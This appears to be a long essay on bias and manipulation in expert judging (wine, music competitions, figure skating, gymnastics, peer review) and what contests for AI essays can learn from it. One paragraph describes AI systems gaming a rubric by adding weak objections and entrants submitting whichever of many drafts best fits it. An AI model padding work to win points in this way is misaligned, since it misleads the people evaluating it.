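Some evidence that judges differ in lasting ways comes from business. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 AI-generated product ideas. Agreement on exact scores was often close to zero and sometimes below it. AI models predicted an expert's scores better when they saw that expert's past scores than when they saw other experts' scores.

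Hirota and colleagues conclude that experts are internally consistent even when they disagree with each other. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may come from accounting for how harsh or generous each expert is. A model can estimate this from an expert's past scores without learning anything about which ideas they like. Experts also agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half, but the measure isn't corrected for chance, so two people who each picked half of the ideas at random would still score about a third.

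Taste counts as noise if the question is whether a different panel would pick the same winner, because new judges bring new tastes, but not if the question is whether the same panel would pick the same winner next week. With the wine figures, a panel of three has a reliability of about 0.61 for the first question and 0.70 for the second.

Taste also changes what "true quality" can mean. In the model, an entry's true quality is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of judges like those on the panel. This definition doesn't require one right answer about which story is best, but it makes quality depend on the kind of judge the organisers recruit.

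That dependence can be extreme. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles by two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. For coherence, the expert panel had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd panel 0.83. Either would pass as a good measuring instrument, yet the correlation between them was only 0.04. (The experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably raised their reliability.)

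The experts and the crowdworkers were apparently responding to different things. Differences between the 16 systems explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' average scores, depending on which of the four qualities was being rated. For the crowdworkers, they explained about 1 per cent, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which article was being summarised. A contest judged by that crowd would have given consistent results that were almost useless for telling which AI system was better. Narayanan points out that this doesn't prove the experts right.

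Some disagreement is hard to put down to taste, though. Spangher and colleagues mention a study in which 109 mathematicians split over whether a single proof was valid. They may have had different standards for how much detail a proof needs, but whether a step follows is not a matter of taste. Philosophers judging an essay can also be wrong about whether its logic holds.

Averaging works badly when most judges miss the same flaw. Suppose eleven of twelve philosophers give an essay 85, and the twelfth notices that its central argument is circular and gives it 40. The average is still about 81, and the model treats the one accurate score as mostly noise.

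## What besides quality moves judges' scores?

Honest and careful judges can all make the same mistake. An essay near the end of the pile, or a skater with a famous name, may gain a few points from everyone on the panel. Adding judges doesn't cancel a shared push like this, and can even make it more decisive. To see why, add a term to the model of scores:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *b*ᵢ is the amount by which every judge raises or lowers entry *i*'s score for reasons unrelated to its quality. Averaging more judges' scores shrinks the noise but leaves *b*ᵢ unchanged. Suppose two essays are equally good, every judge gives one of them 3 extra points, and each judge's noise has a standard deviation of 8.4 points, as in the earlier example. The favoured essay will outscore the other about 60 per cent of the time with one judge, 67 per cent with three and 81 per cent with twelve. With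 100 judges it will almost always win, because averaging removes most of the noise that sometimes put the other essay ahead.

Biases that differ between judges average out. If half of a large panel adds 3 points to long essays and the other half subtracts 3, length has no overall effect. Biases that most judges share are the damaging ones, and checking whether judges agree won't reveal them. Judges may also create agreement deliberately. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, found that figure skating judges moved their scores closer to their colleagues', which destroyed at least 14 per cent of the information in the scores.

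A bias that judges share is hard to find when nobody knows the entries' true quality. Researchers check whether scores vary with something that can't depend on quality, such as the result of a random draw, or they change what the judges can see or know.

### Performing late

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels is a prestigious contest for young violinists and pianists. Its finalists play in an order drawn by lot, so those who play late should be no better, on average, than those who play early. Yet Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that finalists who played towards the end did better. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, also found an advantage in playing late.

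The draw makes this good evidence that order matters, but twelve finalists per contest are too few to measure the effect precisely. If order made no difference, the pianist who opened the final would finish 6.5th on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 places. Over eleven competitions, chance alone would move that average by at least one place, up or down, about a third of the time.

Late finalists might also give better performances, because the final includes a new concerto written for the competition and the orchestra has had more practice at it by the end of the week. The judges would then be scoring what they hear correctly, but the contest itself would favor late finalists. The result would be just as misleading to someone who wants to know which pianist is best.

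*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that later performers also scored higher in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the European and world figure skating championships. Eurovision juries gave their scores after hearing every song, while skating judges marked each skater in turn, so forgetting the early performances can't be the whole explanation. The skating result is harder to interpret than the Queen Elisabeth one because skaters who do well in the first round traditionally go later in the second, so later skaters in that round are better on average. CBS News reported that the researchers suggested drawing the first-round order at random and then reversing it for the second.

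One possible explanation for order effects is that judges don't yet know how to use their scale at the start. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges avoid extreme marks until they have a sense of the range. Excellent early performances would then be marked too low and terrible ones too high, which would hurt early entries that should be competing for first place. Gymnastics coaches exploit the effect by putting their best athlete last.

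Performing later doesn't always raise scores. Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, examined 1,239 routines from the 2013 world championships. He at first found that later gymnasts scored higher for execution, but the advantage disappeared once he accounted for the difficulty of their routines. He suggests that elite judges may have learned to correct for order, though he admits that the effect could have vanished by chance.

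### When a lucky draw changes a career

The Queen Elisabeth draw also helps to show whether winners have better careers because they won or because they are better pianists. Ginsburgh and van Ours separated the two explanations in *Expert opinion and compensation*, using data from eleven consecutive piano competitions.

The order of appearance affects a pianist's rank but has nothing to do with ability, so it works as what economists call an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, the method compares pianists who drew late places with those who drew early ones:

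effect of one place = (difference in average later success) / (difference in average rank).

*Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001) reports that high scores themselves affected later success. To illustrate with invented numbers, if late performers finished two places higher on average and later gave 10 per cent more concerts, each place would add about 5 per cent more concerts.

The method assumes that the order of appearance can affect a career only through the result, which could be false. If pianists play better late in the week, a concert promoter in the audience might hire one for the performance and ignore the ranking. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only about 132 finalists. Still, a famous prize very likely helps a young pianist's career, and the draw provides much better evidence than a simple comparison of winners with losers.

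Some of the winners' later success comes from the prize itself. Checking a panel's choices against what happened afterwards can therefore make a jury seem good at predicting who will succeed, even if it picked finalists at random.

### Knowing who is on the ice

In a 2004 experiment, the psychologists Leanne Findlay and Diane Ste-Marie asked figure skating judges to mark recorded performances by skaters, some of whom they knew by reputation. Judges ranked the skaters they knew higher and gave them higher marks for technical merit, but not for artistry, which is surprising because artistry seems more subjective. The experiment was small, and recordings are less demanding to judge than live events, so it is better evidence that reputation can affect judges' scores than of how much it affects them in a championship.

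Memory could be one influence on judges' scores. *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (Tran, 2004) describes laboratory work in which Ste-Marie showed fifteen judges clips of gymnasts to study how memory biases their decisions.

In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty found a similar effect in real skating competitions. Judges relied on earlier results despite explicit instructions not to, which made the rankings less accurate. The events had two stages, and first-stage results determined the order of the second. Two skaters with almost identical first-stage scores could land on opposite sides of a cutoff, which made one look much stronger. The study compared skaters just above and just below such cutoffs, a method called a regression discontinuity design. However, a skater above the cutoff may also perform later, so a study like this has to separate the effect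 of judges' expectations from any advantage of performing late.

A country's reputation may also affect scores. According to NYU Stern, Robert Salomon and David Waguespack compared Olympic sports by how much results depend on officials' opinions, and found that countries with a record of success benefited from subjective judging. This is a different problem from judges deliberately favouring their own country. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment or the cutoff because sports differ in many other ways.

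It can be rational for a judge to consider a skater's reputation. If one performance is a noisy sign of ability, a judge can estimate ability better by combining it with the skater's record. But the judge's job is to mark the performance, and everyone else can already see the record. Someone who thinks highly of an AI system because of its past results, and then treats a prize influenced by those results as new evidence, counts those results twice.

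### Do harder routines get cleaner marks?

Since 2006, separate panels have scored elite gymnasts on difficulty and execution. A harder routine should earn a higher difficulty score, but the execution judges should only take off points for mistakes. Morgan and Rotthoff (2014) found in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* that gymnasts with harder routines at the 2009 world championships also got higher execution scores.

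The link between difficulty and execution scores could also arise because better gymnasts attempt harder routines and perform them more cleanly. Rotthoff's study of the 2013 championships partly accounts for this by comparing each gymnast's scores across events. The link remained for women but not for men.

His estimates for women imply that execution scores change with difficulty according to

0.195*d* − 0.147*d*²,

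where both scores are in standard deviations and *d* is how far the routine's difficulty is above average. Moving from one standard deviation below average to the average raises the execution score by about 0.34 standard deviations. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds only about 0.05, and the curve peaks at about *d* = 0.66. So the estimates suggest a substantial penalty for easy routines but almost no bonus for making a hard one harder. In a version that also considered gymnasts' countries, women from the strongest countries gained much more from difficulty.

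Comparing a gymnast with herself doesn't remove the problem of ability. A woman who is much better on the beam than on the bars will probably choose a harder beam routine and also make fewer mistakes in it. Rotthoff says the ideal test would assign difficulty at random, which championships can't do. The absence of any effect among men is another reason for caution, unless their judges were better at ignoring difficulty. McGee, Downey and Berg, in *Sources of Bias in One-Meter Diving Competitions*, report minimal bias by age or gender but also find a difficulty bias. Divers choose their own dives too, so the same problem of ability applies.

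### Judging music with the sound off

*When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) summarises experiments that the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay published in 2013. She showed people six-second clips of the top three finalists from ten classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Most participants expected sound to help them most, but they did best with silent video. Professional musicians did no better than novices. Even when Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, people picked the winner 48.8 per cent of the time, when random guessing would be right a third of the time.

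Mehr, Scannell and Winner retested the finding with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips, then with new pairs of performers (*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, 2018). Vogt and colleagues also retested it, using clips from four violin competitions that they matched for musical content and camera work.

| Experiment | Chance | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
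|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | 33.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 33.3% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner against runner-up | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner against someone eliminated earlier | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| Vogt and colleagues | 33.3% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

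Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, tested the idea that sound works much better than sight when one performer is clearly stronger. Their 155 participants judged performances on piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed instrument. For both instruments, sight helped more, relative to sound, when the performers were close in quality. But sight clearly beat sound only for closely matched pianists, and sound clearly beat sight only for unevenly matched shamisen players.

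Other attempts to replicate Tsay's finding have failed. In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, Wilbiks and Yi (2022) reused clips from Tsay's later study of ensembles, and people who watched them without sound picked the winner only 35 per cent of the time. In *Sound Judgment*, Scannell (2014) extended the clips to a minute, and participants did no better than chance with sound, video or both.

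The small number of competitions is a serious weakness. Suppose all viewers find the same performer in each trio the most striking to watch, and this has nothing to do with winning. By chance, that performer will still be the winner in at least five of ten competitions about 21 per cent of the time, and in at least two of four about 41 per cent of the time. Recruiting more viewers doesn't help, because they all watch the same musicians. Real viewers disagree more, and Mehr and colleagues found consistent effects across their clips, so the problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest. But the small number of competitions could explain why new clips sometimes change the result.

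These experiments also differ from real judging. A "correct" answer means choosing the original judges' winner, who may not have been the best musician. Those judges also heard entire performances, which contain far more musical information than six-second clips. The Conversation argued that looks might matter only when the choice is hard. That fits the evidence better than Tsay's claim that people rely primarily on sight, but looks could still affect competition results, because choosing between finalists is usually hard.

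### A judge with a stack of AI essays

A judge reading AI essays has to learn what a score of 70 means, so the order in which essays are read could easily affect their scores. The Association for Psychological Science's *Judges and examiners get laxer with practice* reports that Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema found a bias in favour of people and work judged late. If many essays come from similar models and are about equally good, even a small drift in scoring could change the winner.

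But order effects are easier to reduce for essays than for concertos, because each judge can read the essays in a different order. Suppose scores rise steadily by 4 points from the first essay to the last. If twelve judges all use the same order, the last essay gets the full 4-point advantage over the first. If each judge uses a separate random order, the effect of an essay's position varies randomly between judges, and averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of that effect from about 1.2 points to 0.3. Judges can also reread the early essays.

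Seeing the name of a system they know would probably affect judges' scores. A judge who expects good philosophy from a famous model may read an obscure paragraph as deep, but read the same paragraph from an unknown model as confused. Expectations could also lower an AI's score, for instance if a philosopher assumes that no model can have an original idea. An essay from an unidentified system would not be subject to this bias unless the judge recognised the system's style. Authors' names raise the same problem in peer review.

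Judges might also give higher marks to essays on ambitious-looking topics, though the gymnastics evidence is too weak to establish this. An essay that promises to solve the problem of free will could get generous marks for rigour because the attempt is impressive. A gymnast who tries a harder routine risks falling, but a model can produce a grand thesis as easily as a modest one, and judges may find its failure harder to see than a fall. Philosophers can reasonably count ambition as part of an essay's quality, so rewarding it is a bias only when it raises marks for something else, such as the validity of the argument. Researchers could test for this bias by randomly giving judges the same argument with either a grand introduction or a modest one.

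The visual effects that Tsay studied would not apply directly to essays, which have no face, posture or gestures. But features such as length and polish can impress a reader without improving the argument, and an AI system can control those much more easily than a violinist can control how she looks while playing.

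## Did new scoring rules in sport stop judges from manipulating results?

Honest judges can bias scores without knowing it, but some judges do it on purpose, to help a compatriot or repay a favour. A judge who wants a particular result will look for the marks that produce it under the current rules. International sports bodies have been changing those rules for more than twenty years. The changes reduced some kinds of manipulation but didn't end it, and at least one change probably made it worse.

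### One vote in Salt Lake City

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, the Russian pair Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze beat the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier to the figure skating gold by five judges to four. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, voted for the Russians. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, she then said that the French skating federation had pressured her to favour them. In return, a Russian judge would allegedly support the French couple in ice dance. She later withdrew this claim. An investigation found her guilty of misconduct, and the Canadians also received gold medals while the Russians kept theirs (Newsday, 2026).

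At the time, figure skating used the "6.0 system", in which each judge gave every pair two marks out of 6.0, one for technical merit and one for presentation. Each judge's combined marks determined how that judge ranked the pairs, and only the rankings counted. A pair finished ahead of a rival if most judges ranked it higher.

Each pair's total was half its place in the short programme plus its place in the free skate, and the lowest total won. The Russians placed first in both and the Canadians second, so the Russians finished with 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points and the Canadians with 1 + 2 = 3. If Le Gougne had ranked the Canadians first in the free skate, they would have won gold with 2 points to the Russians' 2.5.

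These rules made a traded vote valuable. Suppose two pairs are equally good and each of nine judges is equally likely to prefer either one. If one judge is certain to vote for a pair, that pair needs at least four of the other eight votes to win, which it gets about 64 per cent of the time. Its federation could raise that chance to about 77 per cent by trading for a second certain vote, and to about 89 per cent with a third.

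France also gave up nothing by trading its judge's vote in the pairs event, because it had no pair in contention for gold. It did have an ice dance couple who could win. A judge who thought the Canadians were slightly better only had to put the Russians a tenth of a point ahead, which looked just like an honest opinion. Because the marks were public, each side could check that the other had kept its promise.

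### Points instead of places

The International Skating Union (ISU) voted to change its scoring system in June 2002 and had replaced it by 2004. The new system separates what skaters do from how well they do it. A technical panel uses video replay to identify each jump, spin and step sequence, and a published table gives each element a base value. A separate panel of judges grades how well the skater performed each element and marks broader qualities such as presentation.

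The ISU introduced a scale in 2018 with grades from −5 to +5, where each step usually changes an element's value by 10 per cent of its base. A jump with a base value of 8 points and an average grade of +2 earns 9.6 points. A judge can no longer reverse a result just by swapping two names in a ranking. But the size of a judge's preference now matters, which it didn't under the 6.0 system, so a judge can have more influence by exaggerating. The technical panel also has a lot of power, because a wrong decision about a jump changes its value for every judge.

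The ISU also tried to disrupt deals between judges. It enlarged the panels, stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, and randomly dropped the scores of three of the twelve judges. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), the economist Eric Zitzewitz criticises dropping scores at random because it amounts to averaging all twelve scores and adding a random number.

He is right, at least for plain averages. A corrupt judge has a three-quarters chance of being among the nine who count, and then has a ninth of the influence. The judge's expected influence is 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12, exactly what it would be if all twelve scores counted. If judges' scores for a skater have a standard deviation of *σ*, the draw adds noise with a standard deviation of

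*σ*√(1/9 − 1/12) = *σ*/6.

With a *σ* of 3 points, that comes to half a point, which is enough to decide a close contest. The statistician Jay Emerson found a case where the draw changed who won a medal. According to Zitzewitz, the ISU appears to have responded by scrambling the order of the scores on its published sheets.

### Dropping the highest and lowest marks

Skating's new system also used a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose nine judges mark a performance and every honest judge gives it 8. If one judge cheats and gives it 10, trimming removes the 10 and one of the 8s, so the average is still 8. If two judges collude and both give it 10, trimming removes only one of the 10s, and the remaining six 8s and one 10 average about 8.29. A plain average of all nine would be 8.44, so trimming removes about a third of what the colluders would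 have gained.

The lone cheat has no effect here only because the honest marks are identical. Suppose instead that the honest marks are 7.5, 7.75, 7.75, 8, 8, 8, 8.25, 8.25 and 8.5, which have a trimmed mean of 8. If a judge whose honest mark is 7.75 gives 10, trimming removes the 10 but keeps the 8.5 it would otherwise have removed, so the trimmed mean rises to about 8.11. The same lie would raise a plain average by 0.25 points, more than twice as much. Giving 20 instead of 10 would not raise the trimmed mean any further.

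Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest marks, might also make judges more honest if they don't want everyone to see their marks crossed out. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) tests this in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until the 2018/19 season, the sport averaged the marks of all five judges. It then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began trimming. The study compares 29,383 marks from before and after the change.

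Before the change, judges scored compatriots 0.365 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the rest of the panel did for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges also became less likely to give a compatriot the panel's highest mark. Before the change they did so about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for unbiased judges on a panel of five. Afterwards they did so 19 per cent of the time for men and 21 per cent for women, compared with about 17 per cent for unbiased judges on a panel of six.

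These results offer encouraging but limited evidence that the new scoring rules reduced bias. The estimated fall is 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the data are also consistent with no fall. In men's finals, the bias dropped from 0.635 to 0.105 points, a statistically significant change, but in women's finals it barely changed. Soon after the new rules, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges, which could also have reduced bias. Snowboard halfpipe has always trimmed its marks, so comparing the two sports might show whether judges were becoming fairer regardless of the rule change.

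Dropping two marks at each end would stop the two colluders in the first example, because it brings the average back to 8, but it would also discard more honest opinions. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) warns that heavy trimming may make vote trading easier. One likely reason is that a judge whose high mark will be dropped needs an accomplice to have much effect. Trimming also hinders honest judges who mark low to offset a biased colleague, because it removes their marks too.

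### Why were ski jumping judges fairer?

Zitzewitz compared figure skating with ski jumping, where judges award points for style. Judges in both sports gave their compatriots higher scores than other judges did, but their colleagues reacted differently in the two sports. In ski jumping, the other four judges gave the athlete slightly lower scores, which cancelled the advantage. For example, if the judge from the athlete's country adds 0.2 points and the other four each subtract 0.05, the plain average stays the same.

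In figure skating, the other judges also tended to give skaters higher scores when a compatriot was on the panel, and these scores accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge. Skaters also gained from having compatriot judges on the panels of other events. This is strong evidence of vote trading, since an ice dance judge can't directly help a pair but can offer something to a judge who can. Federations might produce some of the same pattern by placing more judges in seasons when their skaters were strong, but this would be a less natural explanation.

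Zitzewitz attributes much of the contrast to who chose the judges. Ski jumping's international federation chose the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, while skating's national federations chose the most biased. Ambitious judges seem to have responded to this. Ski jumping judges were less biased at minor competitions, where they still had to earn an Olympic place, while skating judges were more biased there. The comparison covers only two sports, which differ in other ways, but the patterns all fit his explanation.

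Central selection of judges didn't remove national bias from ski jumping. Science Norway describes a later study in which Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 extra points, while the marks for a single jump typically had a standard deviation of only 0.3. The bias was larger among judges from countries perceived as more corrupt.

### Did secrecy help?

The ISU had a reasonable argument for hiding which judge gave which mark. If someone who buys a vote can't check how the judge marked, the judge can secretly break the deal, which makes the deal worth less to the buyer. The same argument supports secret ballots in elections. But secrecy also stops journalists, statisticians and rival teams from checking how each judge marked.

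Zitzewitz found that judging biases became about 20 per cent larger after the ISU introduced anonymity. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that his data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 and 23 events from 2002 to 2004. The ISU changed several other rules at about the same time, so anonymity may not explain the whole increase. For instance, bigger panels give each judge less influence, so a biased judge might exaggerate more to compensate. The ISU had expected anonymity to reduce bias, but it apparently didn't.

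After the ISU ended judges' anonymity in 2016, BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* used the published marks to compare each judge's score with the average of the other judges on the panel. Across more than 1,600 performances, judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 extra points, and the preference appeared in every discipline. In a plain average of nine judges, 3.4 extra points from one judge adds about 0.38 to the final score. That is small compared with totals that can exceed 200, but the gap between top skaters is sometimes smaller.

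### The ice dance final of 2026

A similar dispute arose at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance with 225.82 points, 1.43 more than the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates (The Express Tribune, 2026). The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance. According to Newsday, the Americans would have won without her scores.

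That calculation probably also removes her marks from the rhythm dance, the other half of the event, where she again favoured the French by a wide margin. If nine judges' scores are simply averaged and eight judges see no difference between two couples, a ninth who prefers one couple by eight points adds only about 0.9 points to the gap.

One judge's scores changed the result, but this doesn't prove cheating, because removing the judge who liked the winner most may well change who wins any close contest. The size of the gap is more suspicious, and a consistent pattern over many events would be better evidence still. Newsday also describes Dabouis's marks at the Grand Prix Final two months earlier as questionable. The ISU said it was normal for judges' scores to vary and that it had "full confidence" in them. An ISU panel list from the following season names every judge with their country,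 and includes Dabouis among the nine judges at a junior ice dance event.

In July 2026 the ISU appointed its first Heads of Officials, one for figure skating and one for speed skating, whose work includes evaluating judges and other officials. The ISU will also discuss whether to let skaters contest their marks, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026). Appeals could help with clear errors, such as a misidentified jump, but are less likely to settle whether a performance deserved an 8 or a 9.

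### Scoring the judges

Gymnastics has evaluated its judges more systematically since 2006. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, rebuilt the statistics behind the sport's Judge Evaluation Program using data from 21 competitions from 2013 to 2016. The sport's international federation uses the program to give judges feedback, choose the best ones for major events and look for cheating.

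The program compares each judge's mark, *s*, with the median mark for the routine, *c*. Mercier and Heiniger found that judges disagree much less about excellent routines than about mediocre ones, so the program divides each error by *σ*(*c*), the typical error for routines of that standard:

*m* = (*s* − *c*)/*σ*(*c*).

In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical judging error is 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 but only 0.09 for one worth 9.5. A judge's error divided by the typical error is called *m*. If a judge gives 0.2 points too many, *m* is about 0.65 on the weaker routine, which is ordinary, and about 2.2 on the stronger one, which is unusual. The error on the stronger routine could also change who wins a medal. The judge's overall score is the square root of the average of *m*². A perfect judge would score 0 and a typical one scores about 1. Squaring makes one very bad mark count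 for more than several slightly bad ones.

The federation had hand-picked "reference judges" and given their marks extra weight, but the program showed that, surprisingly, they were on average no more accurate than the rest of the panel. Mercier and Heiniger recommended removing the extra weight.

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) used the same method to look for favouritism. The bias was worst in men's artistic gymnastics, where judges overscored compatriots by about half the typical error, rising to two thirds for the best finalists. For a 9.5 routine, two thirds of the typical error is 0.06 points. Marks go up in steps of 0.1, so this is like giving six out of ten compatriots an extra 0.1. Some judges had biases two or three times the typical error. Judges in trampoline and acrobatic gymnastics showed no national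 bias, and judges in general didn't mark down their compatriots' closest rivals.

National bias changed the medallists in only one artistic gymnastics final in the data. Heiniger and Mercier attribute this to the federation's efforts to keep judges out of finals in which their compatriots compete, and to the removal of extreme marks. Keeping a biased judge off the panel is more reliable than correcting the judge's marks afterwards.

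An important weakness of the method is that it treats the panel's median as the truth. If three of five judges collude, the median will be one of their marks, and the two honest judges will look inaccurate. Judges who know they are being monitored also have a reason to give the marks they expect from their colleagues, which makes the panel's marks less informative. Video review after the event can help because reviewers can reach their own verdict, preferably without knowing the panel's.

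### When organisers choose the corrupt judges

Most of these reforms rely on the people running the competition wanting a fair result, and in Olympic boxing some of them apparently didn't. In 2021 the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren reported on an inquiry, commissioned by boxing's governing body, into judging at the 2016 Games in Rio. He concluded that senior officials had manipulated bouts by choosing referees and judges who would cooperate, and others who were not competent enough to interfere. The inquiry identified around ten suspicious bouts, including the Irish boxer Michael Conlan's loss to Vladimir Nikitin of Russia.

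In Rio, a computer randomly chose three of the five judges whose scores would count. This could make it easier for a minority to fix a bout. When all five scores count, two corrupt judges need at least one honest judge to agree with them. With the draw, both corrupt judges will be among the three chosen 30 per cent of the time, and they can then decide the result by themselves. If three of the five are corrupt, the draw helps a little, because they will have a majority 70 per cent of the time instead of in every bout. But officials who can choose the whole panel can pick more corrupt judges.

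### What a contest for AI work can borrow

Essay and fiction contests probably have less vote trading than figure skating, because most of their judges don't meet year after year and so have few chances to return favours. Scientific conferences are more vulnerable to it, because the same people write and review the papers. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described "collusion rings" in his field, whose members arranged to give each other's papers good reviews. If conference acceptances become a common way to advertise an AI system, developers will have another reason to form collusion rings.

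Judges can have a stake in a result without making a deal. A philosopher might own shares in an AI company, have a student in the contest, or have argued in print that no machine can do philosophy. A brilliant AI essay would embarrass that last judge, and weak AI entries would embarrass an AI enthusiast. Organisers can ask judges to declare such interests and avoid assigning them the entries concerned. Judges with opinions about AI are harder to avoid, since most people who know enough to judge have some, but including judges with opposing views should reduce the overall bias.

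Who chooses the judges matters at least as much as the scoring rules. A company that chooses the judges for a demonstration of its own model is in a position similar to a skating federation's. Even if every judge is honest, the company can choose people who already like the kind of work its model produces. A win is more convincing when someone with nothing to gain from it chose the judges.

Publishing each judge's scores would let outsiders check whether one judge decided the result. But it might make some judges less candid, particularly if they expect colleagues to criticise them for praising an AI essay. The figure skating evidence favours publication, but it comes from a sport where federations put pressure on their own judges. A reasonable compromise would be to hide the judges' names from the public but give the names to independent auditors.

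Auditing individual judges takes many scores. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to essays from one company's models, and the noise in the judge's scores has a standard deviation of 8.4 points, as in the earlier examples. Even if half of the essays come from those models, the judge would have to read about 125 before the estimated bias was likely to be twice its standard error. Men's artistic gymnastics produced more than 46,000 marks in four years, but the organisers of a single essay contest could detect only very large biases. They would learn much more by keeping records on judges who work in several contests.

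Judges could also score essays in parts, as skating judges do. One person might check the citations and whether each step of the argument follows, while others judge whether the thesis is original. A judge who wanted to favour an essay would then have to defend particular marks. But much of what makes an essay good would still be a matter of opinion, and BuzzFeed News found that skating judges favoured skaters from their own countries even under itemised scoring.

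Itemised scoring also encourages entrants to collect points. Skating used to give a 10 per cent bonus to jumps in the second half of a programme, when skaters are tired. Alina Zagitova won Olympic gold in 2018 with every jump of her free skate in the second half, and the International Skating Union then limited the bonus to the last few jumps. Olympic boxing had a similar problem between 1992 and 2012, when judges pressed buttons to count punches. Many boxers landed light, visible punches and then protected their lead.

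Zagitova's jumps were extremely difficult, so the points she collected still reflected skill. An essay can gain points much more easily. If a rubric gives marks for considering objections, an AI system can add five weak objections in seconds, and an entrant can generate hundreds of drafts and submit the one that best matches the rubric. Rubrics for AI essays therefore have to be harder to exploit than rubrics for human work.

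## Does hiding who made an entry make judging fair?

Blinding means hiding from judges who or what made an entry. In a contest for AI work, organisers could hide which person or company is behind an entry, whether an AI system made it, or both. Researchers have tested hiding names for decades. It reduces favouritism towards famous names, though often by less than its supporters hope. Hiding the use of AI is newer and harder, because judges may be able to tell from the writing.

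### One paper, two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a famous author's name affects peer review. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither.

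| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These reviewers had all accepted an invitation that named no author, so the names can't have affected who agreed to review. Smith's name also raised the paper's ratings on all six questions in the journal's form, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate.

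The effect is huge, but it comes from a single paper. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it, so a name could easily change the verdict. A name would probably matter less for a paper that was obviously excellent or bad. The penalty for being unknown may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation often names the author. Researchers who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name.

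In the older experiment, where journals rejected eight of nine papers they had already published, the researchers had replaced the real authors with invented ones at invented, unimpressive institutions. Some of those rejections may therefore have come from prejudice against unknown authors, and some from noise.

### Whole conferences

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how seeing authors' names affected reviews of 500 papers at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the names and two who could not.

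Seeing authors' names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by an estimated 2.10 for papers from four big technology companies, 1.63 for papers with a famous author and 1.58 for papers from top universities. A multiplier of 2.10 would raise a 20 per cent chance of a favourable review to about 34 per cent. The effect of having a female author was not statistically significant.

These estimates may be too high. They adjust for paper quality using the average score of the two blind reviewers, but those reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.38, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.55 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If papers from the big companies were better, the adjustment would remove only a little over half of the difference, and the rest would look like favouritism even if every reviewer ignored the names. Also, when reviewers asked for papers to review, those who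 saw names tended to ask for ones from top institutions. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

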